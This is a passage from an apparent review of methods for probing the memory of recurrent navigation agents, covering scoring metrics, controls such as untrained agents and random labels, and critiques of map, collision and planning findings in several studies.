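Here $g$ usually replaces negative numbers with zero. What counts as a small probe varies. The probe for the blind agents' past positions has intermediate layers of 256 and 128 units, while the map decoder for the same agents expands the agent's final memory through a series of image-processing layers into a grid of 96 by 96 cells. A decoder of that size can learn what houses generally look like. When the agent had travelled along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched. The researchers acknowledge that knowledge of typical layouts contributes to such predictions.

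Any other input to the probe needs the same scrutiny. Janny and colleagues trained one linear probe on the hidden state alone and another that also received the goal and the action just before the pose it had to predict. The second had a much lower error, but some of that improvement came from the extra inputs and isn't evidence of what the agent remembers.

### Scores, and how rare labels distort them

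For a numerical concept such as distance, a common score is the correlation between the true values $c_t$ and the predictions $\hat c_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)(\hat c_t - \bar{\hat c})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat c_t - \bar{\hat c})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true distances, but they may still be wrong. For example, a probe that always predicted half the true distance would have a correlation of 1. Reporting the error in metres alongside the correlation would reveal this.

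Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is often a misleading score for a yes/no concept. If the agent collides on 5% of steps, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* compares its collision probe's accuracy of 98% with the 50% expected from random guessing. But the researchers sampled steps at random and don't mention balancing the two outcomes, so a fairer baseline is the share of the more common outcome, which could be well above 50%.

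The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" step higher than a randomly chosen "no" step. Guessing and constant answers both give 0.5, however rare the concept is. Correlation and AUC are on different scales. For example, Dwivedi and colleagues' probe for free space straight ahead had a correlation of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.75 in their better ObjectNav agent.

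A probe with a good AUC can still produce many false positives when the concept is rare. Suppose the target is visible on 100 of 10,000 steps, and a probe predicts that it is visible on 80 of those steps and on 5% of the rest. Its AUC is about 0.88, but 495 of its positive predictions are wrong and only 14% are right. Reporting this percentage, called precision, alongside AUC helps for rare concepts.

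Researchers usually score maps by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of cells that are free in both the prediction and reality, divided by the number that are free in at least one of them. If 40 cells are free and the probe marks 50 as free, 30 of them correctly, the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5. A trivial baseline that marks every cell as free has an IoU equal to the share of cells that really are free.

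Imbalance affects training too, since a probe can reduce its average error by ignoring the rarer answer. The blind agents' map decoder used focal loss, which multiplies each cell's usual loss by $\alpha(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the decoder gave to the correct answer. The squared factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.9$, so easy cells contribute little to the loss. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.75 for blocked cells and 0.25 for free ones. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the handling of imbalance, the data split, the optimiser and when training stops among the settings that probes are sensitive to. A probe and its controls should therefore have identical settings.

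### Comparing with an untrained agent

A probe can do surprisingly well on an untrained agent, because a recurrent unit with random weights still mixes its inputs into the hidden state and retains some information about earlier inputs, which fades over time.

Dwivedi and colleagues used two kinds of untrained agent. In one, the visual encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and only the recurrent unit was random. In the other, both parts were random. An improvement over the first kind comes from learning to navigate, but an agent could improve on the second merely by learning to process images.

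*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* adds a memory filled with zeros as a control. In one experiment, a second agent starts with the first agent's final memory and repeats the journey. The second agent did no better with an untrained agent's memory than with zeros, so any information left in the untrained agent's memory was no use for that task. The untrained agent also helps test whether the map decoder relies on what it has learned about typical house layouts. Its decoder had the same opportunity to learn those layouts, but its average IoU was 12.5%, compared with 32.5% for the trained agent.

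If the probe scores as well on the untrained agent as on the trained one, the information is present but training didn't add it. The score on an untrained agent also depends on its random weights, so the comparison needs more than one untrained agent.

### Probing the inputs and switching them off

Another control is to train the same kind of probe on what the agent receives at that step, such as the encoded image, the goal and any sensor readings. If this probe does as well as the one on the hidden state, memory isn't needed to explain the result. This may well happen with target visibility, since one image is enough to determine it. The hidden-state probe should do clearly better at identifying places the agent has visited before.

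The comparison is fair only if the baseline is strong. A linear probe on raw pixels would fail at almost everything, so any hidden state would look good beside it. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a language model has already seen a set of test questions, requires a baseline that is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets being compared. For a navigation agent, the surface features should include the step number, the last action and the goal category, all of which can predict a label without any knowledge of the room.

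Researchers can also disable one of the agent's inputs and record its hidden states again. For the PointNav agents, Dwivedi and colleagues replaced the position sensor's readings with random noise in one test and the camera image with zeros in another. If a probe can still decode a concept without the camera image, vision can't be the agent's only source of information about that concept.

A drop in the score is harder to interpret. The agent never received a blank image or a random position in training, so these inputs may disrupt its hidden state in ways unrelated to the concept. Noise also differs from zeros because it indicates a new, false movement at every step. More realistic replacements, such as readings from other scenes, would help. Janny and colleagues substituted such readings one input at a time to measure how much each input contributed to navigation, and the same method would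 work when recording states for a probe.

### Random labels

An untrained agent tests what the training added, but it is a poor test of what the probe can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed that problem for language models. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

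$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on real labels} - \text{score on control labels}$$

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity means researchers can't tell whether the probe has found the property or exploited something else. Low selectivity doesn't show that the property is absent.

Hewitt and Liang's control needs some adaptation for navigation. In their version, the probe can do well only on words that appear in both training and test data. The nearest equivalent of a word might be a location in a room, but with separate test rooms, no location appears in both sets. Every probe would then score at chance on the control, so every result would look selective. The random labels have to be attached to something that appears in both sets, such as the goal category or the step number.

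*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for position when probing a language model's written reasoning, where later states are known to behave differently from earlier ones. One control gives all states at the same position in the sequence the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves whatever position alone could predict. On average, probes trained on the real labels scored 0.28 higher in AUC than the second control in one model and 0.26 higher in another.

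*Refit the Probe* (2026) offers another method suited to episodes, which is to swap whole sequences of labels, pairing the hidden states of one sequence with the labels of another. For an agent, the labels from episode 7 might go with the hidden states from episode 12. Shuffling individual steps would produce labels that flicker at random, which no real concept does. Swapped sequences still change as slowly as the real ones and drift over the episode, so they are a harder control to beat. In that paper, control probes did no better than position alone would allow. On one task they averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, against 24.23% for position, while the real probes reached 100%.

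One shuffle isn't enough to show how much a control score varies by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) ran two controls that differed more in their spread than in their averages, and measured each result in units of that spread. If the control scores average 0.52, a real score of 0.60 is eight standard deviations above that average when the standard deviation is 0.01, but only two when it is 0.04.

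| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | Any network of this design would do | Training may have added something correlated with the concept |
| Probe on inputs | The current observation is enough | A stronger probe on the inputs might succeed |
| Input switched off | That input is the only source | A drop may come from the disturbance |
| Random label per step number or goal | The probe memorises labels for recurring situations | The probe may compute the concept from other information |
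| Label sequences swapped between episodes | Slow changes and trends over time are enough | The hidden state may contain a correlated concept |

### How flexible should a probe be?

The argument for simple probes is that a flexible one may compute a concept the agent does not represent. If the hidden state contains the two distances and the angle that give the distance from the start by the law of cosines, deep trees could approximate that calculation. The agent would then appear to represent its distance from the start, when only the probe had calculated it. In general, a sufficiently powerful probe can extract anything that follows from the information in the hidden state.

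An agent may encode a concept in a form that a linear probe can't extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in language models where a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. A recurrent agent's linear policy layer is some reason to start with linear probes, since it can use only weighted sums of the hidden state to choose the current action. But the recurrent unit also processes the hidden state non-linearly to produce the next one, so a concept that the policy can't use now could still influence its choice a step later.

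Hewitt and Liang's numbers show how little accuracy says about this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point in accuracy and could memorise nearly everything. Cutting it to ten units barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly disables parts of it during training, but this didn't reliably help. On the harder task of finding which word in a sentence another depends on, however, a network with two intermediate layers was more accurate than a simpler probe (92.8% against 91.0%), even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned both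 for selectivity. So some of the information seemed to be non-linear, although a network with one intermediate layer reached only 90.5%.

Their study also shows the risk of using an untrained network as the only control. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network, so accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. The untrained network made individual words easier to identify, and the probe could rely on that to reach high accuracy.

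*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that random labels make for an unnatural task, best solved by pure memorising, so the control may not measure the ability that matters. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts properties with a learned prompt reached 74.48% on random labels. That would make it the least selective method compared, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper proposes that the representation, and not only the probe, may contribute to success on random labels. This is a concern for agents because, if the hidden state contains an accurate step count, even a simple probe will fairly easily learn random labels assigned to each step number.

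Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it does. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits a small block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on with ever more training data. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one at 0.5 costs a full bit. With $K$ possible labels, blocks ending at steps $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, and $p_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

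$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{t = t_i + 1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(c_t \mid h_t)$$

The code is short if the probe can learn the concept from a few examples and long if it has to memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random labels was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Code length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On the next layer up, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the untrained network's code was 53% longer.

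Measuring code length seems the most useful answer to the dispute, because researchers no longer have to decide in advance how flexible a probe may be. Voita and Titov varied the probe's settings in ten ways and got stable code lengths, while accuracy on the lowest layer favoured the random labels in eight of the ten. Each block of navigation data would have to come from new rooms, since the similarity of neighbouring steps would otherwise shorten the code artificially. Researchers would also have to convert distances and angles into classes.

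In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the right kind of probe from first principles. They prove that if two language models always give the same outputs, under certain conditions their final hidden states differ only by an affine map, which is a linear transformation plus a shift. A fair family of probes should be able to find the same things before and after such a map is applied. They show that, among families of limited size, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of hidden-state entries. Decision trees don't qualify because each test uses one entry, and mixing the entries changes what a tree of a given depth can find.

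A full degree-2 probe for 512 units would have 131,841 coefficients, far too many for 28,000 steps. Lee and Kondor use a reduced version that multiplies two weighted sums, which raised AUC by 17 to 20 points over linear probes on one language task. Their proof doesn't carry over directly to navigation agents because it requires at least as many independent outputs as hidden entries. A language model with a large vocabulary can meet this requirement, but the blind agents have only four actions. A recurrent unit's gates also act on each entry separately, so its entries aren't as interchangeable as the proof assumes. Trees are therefore easier to defend for a GRU than for a language model's last layer.

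The choice between linear and neural-network probes often makes little difference to the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that neural-network probes for direction and orientation scored higher than linear ones across several models but led to the same conclusions. Running both kinds, each with its own controls, takes little extra work. If only the neural-network probe succeeds, the result supports the claim that the concept can be computed from the hidden state, but not the stronger claim that the agent has computed it.

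### A high score that vanishes

Suppose a researcher probes an ObjectNav agent for whether it has been at its current location before. The data and results here are invented. The test set has 40 episodes of 400 steps each, all in new rooms. Most places are new to the agent early in an episode, so the label is "yes" on 20% of the first 200 steps and 80% of the last 200. Over the whole episode, the labels are balanced, with "yes" on half the steps.

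The probe has an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.80. The same probe has an AUC of 0.60 on an untrained agent and 0.50 when the labels are shuffled across all steps. These results might suggest that the agent learned to remember where it has been.

But the agent may simply have learned to keep track of time, which helps it decide when to give up on one part of a room. A probe that detects only whether the episode is past its midpoint would predict "no" for the first 200 steps and "yes" for the rest. It would be right on 80% of steps, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, giving an AUC of 0.80.

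The researcher therefore adds three tests that take time into account:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained agent, real labels | 0.80 |
| Untrained agent, real labels | 0.60 |
| Trained agent, labels shuffled across all steps | 0.50 |
| Probe given only the step number | 0.80 |
| Trained agent, labels shuffled within each half of the episodes | 0.80 |
| Trained agent, real labels, each half scored separately | 0.50 |

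The step number alone predicts the labels as well as the hidden state does. Shuffling the labels within each half destroys any connection with particular places but keeps the proportions of 20% and 80%. The score doesn't change, so selectivity against this control is zero. Within either half, the probe can't distinguish old places from new ones, so it is detecting only elapsed time. If the original AUC had been 0.90, the step number would have left 0.10 unexplained, and memory of places would have been a reasonable candidate.

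Comparing with an untrained agent didn't reveal the problem because the trained agent had learned to track time. Dwivedi and colleagues also used untrained agents as the comparison for their visit-history probes, so the same explanation could also apply to their results.

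## What probes have found in navigation agents

An agent's input strongly affects which concepts a probe can find in its hidden state. Probes usually find a concept that a sensor supplies, even in agents with random weights. They less often find a concept that the agent must work out from several observations, and they find it mostly in agents that need it.

Four studies of recurrent agents provide most of the evidence. Dwivedi and colleagues probed agents with a camera, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* covers agents that sense only their own movement, and Janny and colleagues probed the agent that steers their robot. In the newest study, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM policy with 64 units to fly a simulated drone across a 20 m square without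 hitting any of ten other aircraft. By design, the drone receives the positions of at most three nearby aircraft, refreshed every two to six steps, and the location of its destination on only five of every 45 steps. The task requires memory, since a version without it never got far beyond a 10% success rate, even with just three other aircraft.

| Agents | Received during the episode | Probe | Compared with |
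|---|---|---|---|
| Dwivedi and colleagues, ObjectNav | Camera image, goal category | Boosted trees | Untrained agents |
| Dwivedi and colleagues, PointNav | Camera image, distance and direction of the target | Boosted trees | Untrained agents |
| Blind agents | Position and heading relative to the start, goal position, previous action | Logistic regression, neural networks | Untrained agent (maps), mismatched memories (positions), guessing (collisions) |
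| Janny and colleagues, robot | Camera image, range scan, two estimates of its own position, goal position, previous action | Linear probes, neural networks | Each other |
| Conrad and colleagues, drone | Nearby aircraft, distances to the boundaries, destination, its own last turns | Linear | Always predicting the average |

### Free space

A probe could decode information about free floor from the better ObjectNav agent of Dwivedi and colleagues. For the point two grid steps straight ahead, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the labels and an AUC of 0.75. Probes did much worse on the other three ObjectNav models, two of which were untrained. The third was a trained agent with the small visual encoder, and it found its target in only 12.4% of episodes.

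The most informative of these comparisons is with the untrained agent that had the same pretrained encoder, because the difference must come from the recurrent unit. After training, that unit preserved information about free floor space that a random one loses.

The score fell as the point moved from the front of the agent round to its back, then rose again on the other side. Points four and six grid steps away showed the same pattern. The camera faces forward, so most of the information probably came from the current image rather than from memory. The scores behind the agent could also be low because it has often just crossed that floor. The label there may nearly always be "yes", and a label that hardly varies tends to give a low correlation.

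In PointNav agents, the probe could predict free floor at every angle, but it could do so in untrained agents too. To find out why, the researchers disabled one input at a time. When they replaced the position sensor's readings with random noise, free floor was again easier to predict in front of the agent than behind it. When they blanked the image, it was easier to predict behind the agent, presumably because the position readings reveal where the agent has just been. The probe therefore probably worked at every angle in the intact agents because the camera provided information about the front and the position sensor about the back, and even a random recurrent unit preserved enough of both.

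With the sensor disabled, training didn't improve the score of the PointNav agent with the ready-trained encoder. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs already provides all the information about free space that PointNav needs. That may be right, but in the ObjectNav agent, the trained recurrent unit preserved much more information than a random one behind the same encoder. The PointNav agent may instead never have learned to preserve the rest of the information from its encoder. It reached its goal in 92.5% of episodes, so it evidently didn't need it. Training did improve the score for the point straight ahead in the PointNav agent with the small encoder, which started from random weights.

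### The target

In ObjectNav, probes predicted the target's distance, direction, visibility and pixel area more accurately from the better trained agent than from the other three models. This is notable because the agent has to relate the image to the goal category to determine whether the target is visible. A random recurrent unit mixes the two inputs but isn't trained to match them. The result doesn't show that the agent remembers the target once it is out of view. Testing that would require separate scores for steps with and without the target in view.

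SHAP attributed much of the probe's prediction of visibility to a few hidden units. The most relevant, unit 10, had a high value when the target was visible. In Dwivedi and colleagues' example, the target was a bowl, and the unit's value was negative when the bowl was about 3 m away, almost straight ahead, and positive at about 1 m. They call unit 10 a target visibility unit, but the example fits a nearness unit equally well. The visibility label may itself combine visibility and nearness, if they kept AI2-THOR's default distance limit. Unit 402 had a similar role for free space, with a positive value when an obstacle blocked the way ahead and a negative value when the way was clear.

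The PointNav results show only that the probing method works. A sensor gives PointNav agents the target's distance and direction, and the probe recovered both even from untrained agents. When noise replaced the sensor's readings, the probe could not recover them from any of the models.

### What increased during training

Dwivedi and colleagues also probed versions of the ObjectNav agent saved at different points in its training. The scores for target visibility, visit history and free space rose much more than those for the other concepts. The researchers take this as a sign that these three concepts matter for the task.

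The comparison across training is better evidence for a weaker claim, that the information comes from training and not from the network's design. An agent can gain useful and useless information at the same time, and better tracking of elapsed time alone could raise the score for visit history. A random network differs from a trained one in almost every respect, which weakens the untrained control. Two saved versions of the same agent are much more alike, so comparing them at least avoids that problem.

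### Places the agent has been

The probe predicted visit history more accurately from the better ObjectNav agent than from the other three models, although elapsed time could explain some or all of the difference. In PointNav, it couldn't predict visit history from the trained agents, but it did slightly better on the untrained ones with a blank image. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the position sensor gives the same reading whenever the agent returns to the same place, and that the trained agents discard this information because PointNav doesn't require it. But the probe can detect a repeated reading only if the hidden state still contains the earlier one. A random recurrent unit soon loses old inputs, so the probe was probably detecting steps on which the agent hadn't moved.

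Probes predicted the ObjectNav agent's distance from its starting point only slightly better than in the controls, and predicted the direction of the starting point no better. This is unsurprising, since this agent has no position sensor and little use for the information.

In PointNav, the probe could predict distance from the start only in trained agents with a working position sensor. Overlap with distance to the target explains part of this result, but not why the probe failed on untrained agents, since distance to the target could be decoded from them too. It may have failed because calculating distance from the start also requires the target's distance at the first step. For example, an agent that walks straight towards a target 5 m away and has 2 m left must be 3 m from its start. A random recurrent unit would lose the initial distance within a few steps, but training could teach the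 agent to keep it.

This might explain why the unit most relevant to the prediction hardly changed in value, which puzzled Dwivedi and colleagues. A unit that stores the initial distance should stay constant throughout an episode and differ only between episodes. The researchers measured a variance of $4.9 \times 10^{-9}$ for this unit across the validation episodes, a standard deviation of about 0.00007. Differences this small are hard to see on a plot, but a decision tree can still use them because it only compares each value with a threshold. Plotting the unit's average value in each episode against the initial distance would test this idea.

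**Past positions.** The blind agents receive their current position relative to the start at every step, so finding it in their memory would prove little. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* instead reports how well a neural network can predict, from an agent's memory, where the agent was up to 256 steps earlier. For 100 steps earlier, the average error was 1.0 m. Control networks trained on memories from unrelated trajectories had an error of 3.2 m.

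The control is somewhat too weak. A decoder given the wrong trajectory's memory lacks the agent's present position and goal as well as its past. Someone who knew only the position and goal could guess that the agent had come from roughly the direction of the start, and their error would probably be well below 3.2 m. A decoder trained on the agent's current inputs would show how much of the improvement requires memory.

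The errors were also larger in some places than others. The researchers hand-marked every detour, a stretch of path that forms an approximate loop, in 216 episodes. About 62% of the episodes had at least one, and the average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.23 m. A decoder that marked previously visited places on a map was less confident about places on a detour than about the rest of the route. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what is relevant to reaching the goal.

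Their numerical comparison may exaggerate the effect. It divides the error by the distance between the agent's present and past positions. A loop brings the agent back close to where it was, so the same error in metres becomes a larger relative error. However, a memory transplant in the same study independently supports the conclusion, because a second agent given the first one's memory left out many of the detours.

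Conrad and colleagues fitted linear probes on the drone's flights from 250 random seeds and tested them on its flights from 250 others. They scored the probes as 1 minus the squared error, after rescaling each quantity to a standard deviation of 1, so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for the drone's current position and 0.72 for its distance from the nearest aircraft. They scored between 0.72 and 0.84 for the same quantities 10 steps earlier, and between 0.55 and 0.64 for 30 steps earlier. The researchers interpret the decline as a gradually fading memory.

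But the drone moves only 0.15 m per step, so its position a few steps ago is always close to its present one. Its present position follows directly from its inputs, which include the distances to the boundaries of the square. Suppose a probe knew the present position exactly and gave it as the answer for $k$ steps ago. If the drone flies straight and its positions are spread evenly over the square, the score for each coordinate would be about

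$$D_k \approx 1 - \frac{(0.15k)^2/2}{20^2/12}$$

The numerator is the average squared distance the drone has moved along one axis, and the denominator is the variance of an evenly spread position. This gives 0.97 for 10 steps and 0.70 for 30 steps, both higher than the real probes' scores. These figures would be lower if positions clustered in part of the square, but they show that past positions can be decodable without any memory of the past. Running the same probes on the drone's current inputs would be a fairer baseline, as would running them on an untrained LSTM, which the paper doesn't include.

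### What happens when someone else steers

Conrad and colleagues designed their main experiment to study safety overrides, but it is also relevant to the human paths that Dwivedi and colleagues used for recording. A supervisor took over the drone's steering for 10 or 20 steps while the LSTM continued to update its hidden state. The researchers then compared each flight with an undisturbed one with the same starting conditions.

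Between 15 and 60 steps after the drone regained control, the probes recovered less information from the interrupted flights. The losses were largest and most consistent for past quantities and for the drone's next action. They were generally smaller for current quantities, since new observations can restore information about them. These results account for the lower accuracy of probes fitted on normal flights when applied to unfamiliar hidden states. The policy had also been trained with interruptions, so they weren't entirely new to it.

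In Dwivedi and colleagues' recordings, a person steered for the whole episode. If the drone result carries over, the steering would have lowered the scores for visit history and distance from the start more than the scores for what was in view. Low scores for those two concepts are therefore weaker evidence that the agents don't encode them when they navigate freely. The comparison isn't exact, because Dwivedi and colleagues fitted and tested their probes on the same kind of path, and the drone's hidden state also reflected a real change of course.

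### Collisions

Two of the studies seem to contradict each other on collisions. In the study by Dwivedi and colleagues, the probe predicted collisions little better from the trained ObjectNav models than from untrained ones, and it failed altogether for the PointNav agents. In the study of blind agents, a linear probe predicted collisions correctly 98% of the time.

The blind agents' information was also concentrated in a few units. The researchers retrained the probe with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, then kept only the 10 of 3,072 units with the largest weights. Accuracy was still 96%. They plotted the 10 values in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together, and found four clusters. One contained collisions, one contained successful forward moves, and two contained turns. Together, the 10 units indicated what the agent had just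 tried to do and whether it had worked.

The agents' inputs explain part of the disagreement. A blind agent receives its exact position and its previous action. If the action was "forward" and the position has changed by less than the usual 25 cm, the agent has hit something, so it can detect a collision with one subtraction. The ObjectNav agents receive neither their position nor their previous action. They could detect a collision only by comparing the current image with the last one and finding them identical.

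However, the PointNav agents of Dwivedi and colleagues did have a position sensor, and its reading also stays the same after a collision. Information about collisions was therefore available to them, but the probe couldn't find it. With a blank image, the probe did slightly better on untrained agents than on trained ones, as it had for visit history. Training seems to have removed information that a random network would have passed on.

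The remaining difference is whether the agent has any use for information about collisions. A blind agent can only find a wall by bumping into it, so the outcome of each move is its main source of knowledge about the building. An agent with a camera can usually see the wall first. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* reports that its blind agents followed walls for most of an episode, which would be hard without detecting collisions. When the researchers trained blind agents in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents memorised the shortest paths and no longer followed walls. Probing those agents for collisions would test this explanation well, because they have the same sensors but much less need to detect collisions.

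Differences between the probes are a less likely cause. Dwivedi and colleagues used boosted trees, which could easily have found 10 informative units if there had been any. They had far fewer training steps, but the human paths included deliberate collisions. Timing probably isn't the cause either. The blind agents' probe uses the hidden state after the collision, and Dwivedi and colleagues also seem to have recorded the state and the label at the same moment after each action.

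The researchers compared the 98% result only with guessing and left out an important control, an untrained LSTM. An untrained LSTM also receives the position and the previous action, so a linear probe might recover collisions from it fairly well. The concentration in 10 units would be harder to explain that way, because random weights tend to spread information over the whole hidden state.

### Maps

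The disagreement over maps is about agents that can see. Janny and colleagues found maps in the memory of their robot's agent, but the researchers who found maps in blind agents found no conclusive evidence of them in an agent with a depth camera.

In the blind-agent study, the decoder used the hidden state from the end of an episode to predict a plan of the building in a fixed frame, covering only the area within 2.5 m of the agent's path. Over 5,000 episodes in unfamiliar buildings, the average IoU was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained one. Because the agent couldn't see, any information about the building had to come from its movements and collisions.

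The same procedure on the depth-camera agent gave an IoU of 40.1% for the trained version and 42.9% for the untrained one, so by this measure training made the map slightly worse. But the researchers also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on free cells and on blocked cells. By that measure the trained agent scored higher, at 61.8% compared with 53.1%.

IoU and balanced accuracy can rank two decoders differently. Suppose a map has 1,000 cells and 400 are free. A decoder that marks every cell as free, regardless of its input, has an IoU of 400/1,000, or 40%, and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A second decoder finds 240 of the free cells and wrongly marks 220 of the 600 blocked cells as free. Its balanced accuracy is higher, at 62%, because it has learned something about the building, but its IoU is lower, at 240/620, or 39%.

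The untrained agent's balanced accuracy of 53.1% is close to the 50% expected by chance, so its higher IoU may mean little. The trained agent probably retained some information about the layout. The researchers regard the evidence as inconclusive, which is reasonable given that the trained agent's balanced accuracy was only 61.8%.

The decoder produced maps with a higher IoU for the depth-camera agent (40.1%) than for the blind agents (32.5%), but the order reverses when the scores are compared with those of untrained agents. The two experiments used different sets of buildings, so neither figure is meaningful without its own control.

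Janny and colleagues gave their probing network a much smaller task, which was to map a 3 m by 3 m square centred on the robot from the hidden state at that moment. They trained it in simulated buildings and tested it on their own building, both in simulation and with recordings from 14 real episodes. When they laid the predicted maps over the floor plan, the free areas matched the real ones closely, including around doors and glass walls.

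| | Blind agents | Depth-camera agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Own position and heading | Depth image, own position and heading | Camera image, range scan, own position |
| Frame | Allocentric | Allocentric | Egocentric |
| Area | Within 2.5 m of any place visited | Within 2.5 m of any place visited | 3 m by 3 m around the robot |
| Hidden state | End of episode | End of episode | Throughout the route |
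| Trained agent | IoU 32.5% | IoU 40.1%, balanced accuracy 61.8% | Close match with the floor plan |
| Untrained agent | IoU 12.5% | IoU 42.9%, balanced accuracy 53.1% | No result in the main text |

These differences resolve the contradiction. A decoder that draws the whole route from the final hidden state needs information about rooms the agent left hundreds of steps ago. Drawing the robot's immediate surroundings requires little more than the range scan, an agent input that measures the distance to obstacles. The egocentric frame makes this easier still, because the scan is already centred on the robot.

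The maps predicted in Janny and colleagues' study had large errors in the sensors' dead zone, where the scan has no readings. This suggests that the predictions were based mostly on the scan, because the robot must often have passed or seen those spots a moment earlier, and a good memory of the surroundings should have filled the gap. The glass walls are evidence against this, since depth sensors often miss glass and the agent may have needed its camera or its memory there. Scoring the cells inside and outside the current field of view separately would help to settle the question, and so would training a probe on the scan itself.

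Understood this way, the robot's maps agree with what Dwivedi and colleagues found in ObjectNav. Their 36 points form a crude egocentric map, which was most accurate where the camera was pointing. In both cases the hidden state encodes where the floor around the agent is currently free. Neither study shows that a sighted agent keeps a map of places it has left.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* suggests why sighted agents might not need to remember a floor plan. An agent that can see can fill in the details of a room whenever it is there, so it may only need a sparser record, such as which places connect to which. A decoder that has to draw an exact floor plan would largely miss such a record. The paper also suggests that vision may allow easier solutions, so that training never forces the agent to build a map. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has direct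 support from the probes so far.

### Where the agent is about to go

Predicting an agent's future positions from its hidden state tests whether that state contains something like a plan. For the blind agents, the predictions were better than chance 10 steps ahead. Over longer periods, the error in metres was no better than chance, and the error relative to the distance moved was worse than chance. The researchers traced this to large errors when the agent backtracked. Such errors are to be expected, because an agent trained to be quick wouldn't enter a dead end if it had the information to avoid it.

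Janny and colleagues looked 20 steps ahead, or about six seconds, and tested their probes on 39,000 simulated trajectories in unfamiliar buildings. These results come from the simulator, not the physical robot.

| Method | Position error |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 0.767 m |
| The agent's own recurrent unit, run forward without new observations | 0.564 m |
| Linear probe that also receives the goal and the action just before the predicted pose | 0.441 m |

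The heading errors rank in the same order. The lowest position error is partly due to the probe's extra inputs, so the forward run is more interesting. It uses the agent's memory-update rule to extend the sequence of hidden states into the future, and a trained network then converts those states into poses. Because the forward run did better than the linear probe, the update rule may contain a usable model of how the robot moves, though the trained network could also have contributed to the result.

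Janny and colleagues consider an error of 0.767 m "arguably quite low", given that some turns depend on things the robot has yet to see. The simulated robot can travel at up to 1 m/s, so it could move as much as 6 m in six seconds. The main text doesn't include a simple baseline, however. The agent's inputs include an estimate of its current velocity, and a forecast that assumed the same velocity for six seconds might do quite well in a corridor. The main text also lacks a comparison with an untrained agent, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from inputs that any recurrent unit passes on. Without these comparisons, the results are consistent with either a short-term plan or a robot that mostly keeps going in the same direction. The plotted examples give some evidence of a plan, because the predicted paths turn at about the same places as the real ones.

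The drone results have a similar weakness. Conrad and colleagues could predict the distance to the nearest aircraft 10 and 30 steps ahead with scores of 0.70 and 0.69, almost the same as for the current distance (0.72). Such a small decline is surprising because the aircraft change course at random. One possible reason is that many flights end soon after the steps used for testing, and the researchers mention that a future value is often close to the present one when little of the flight is left. The drone's next action had the highest score, 0.91, but the policy computes its action from the same hidden state, so this result is a check on the method and only weak evidence of planning.

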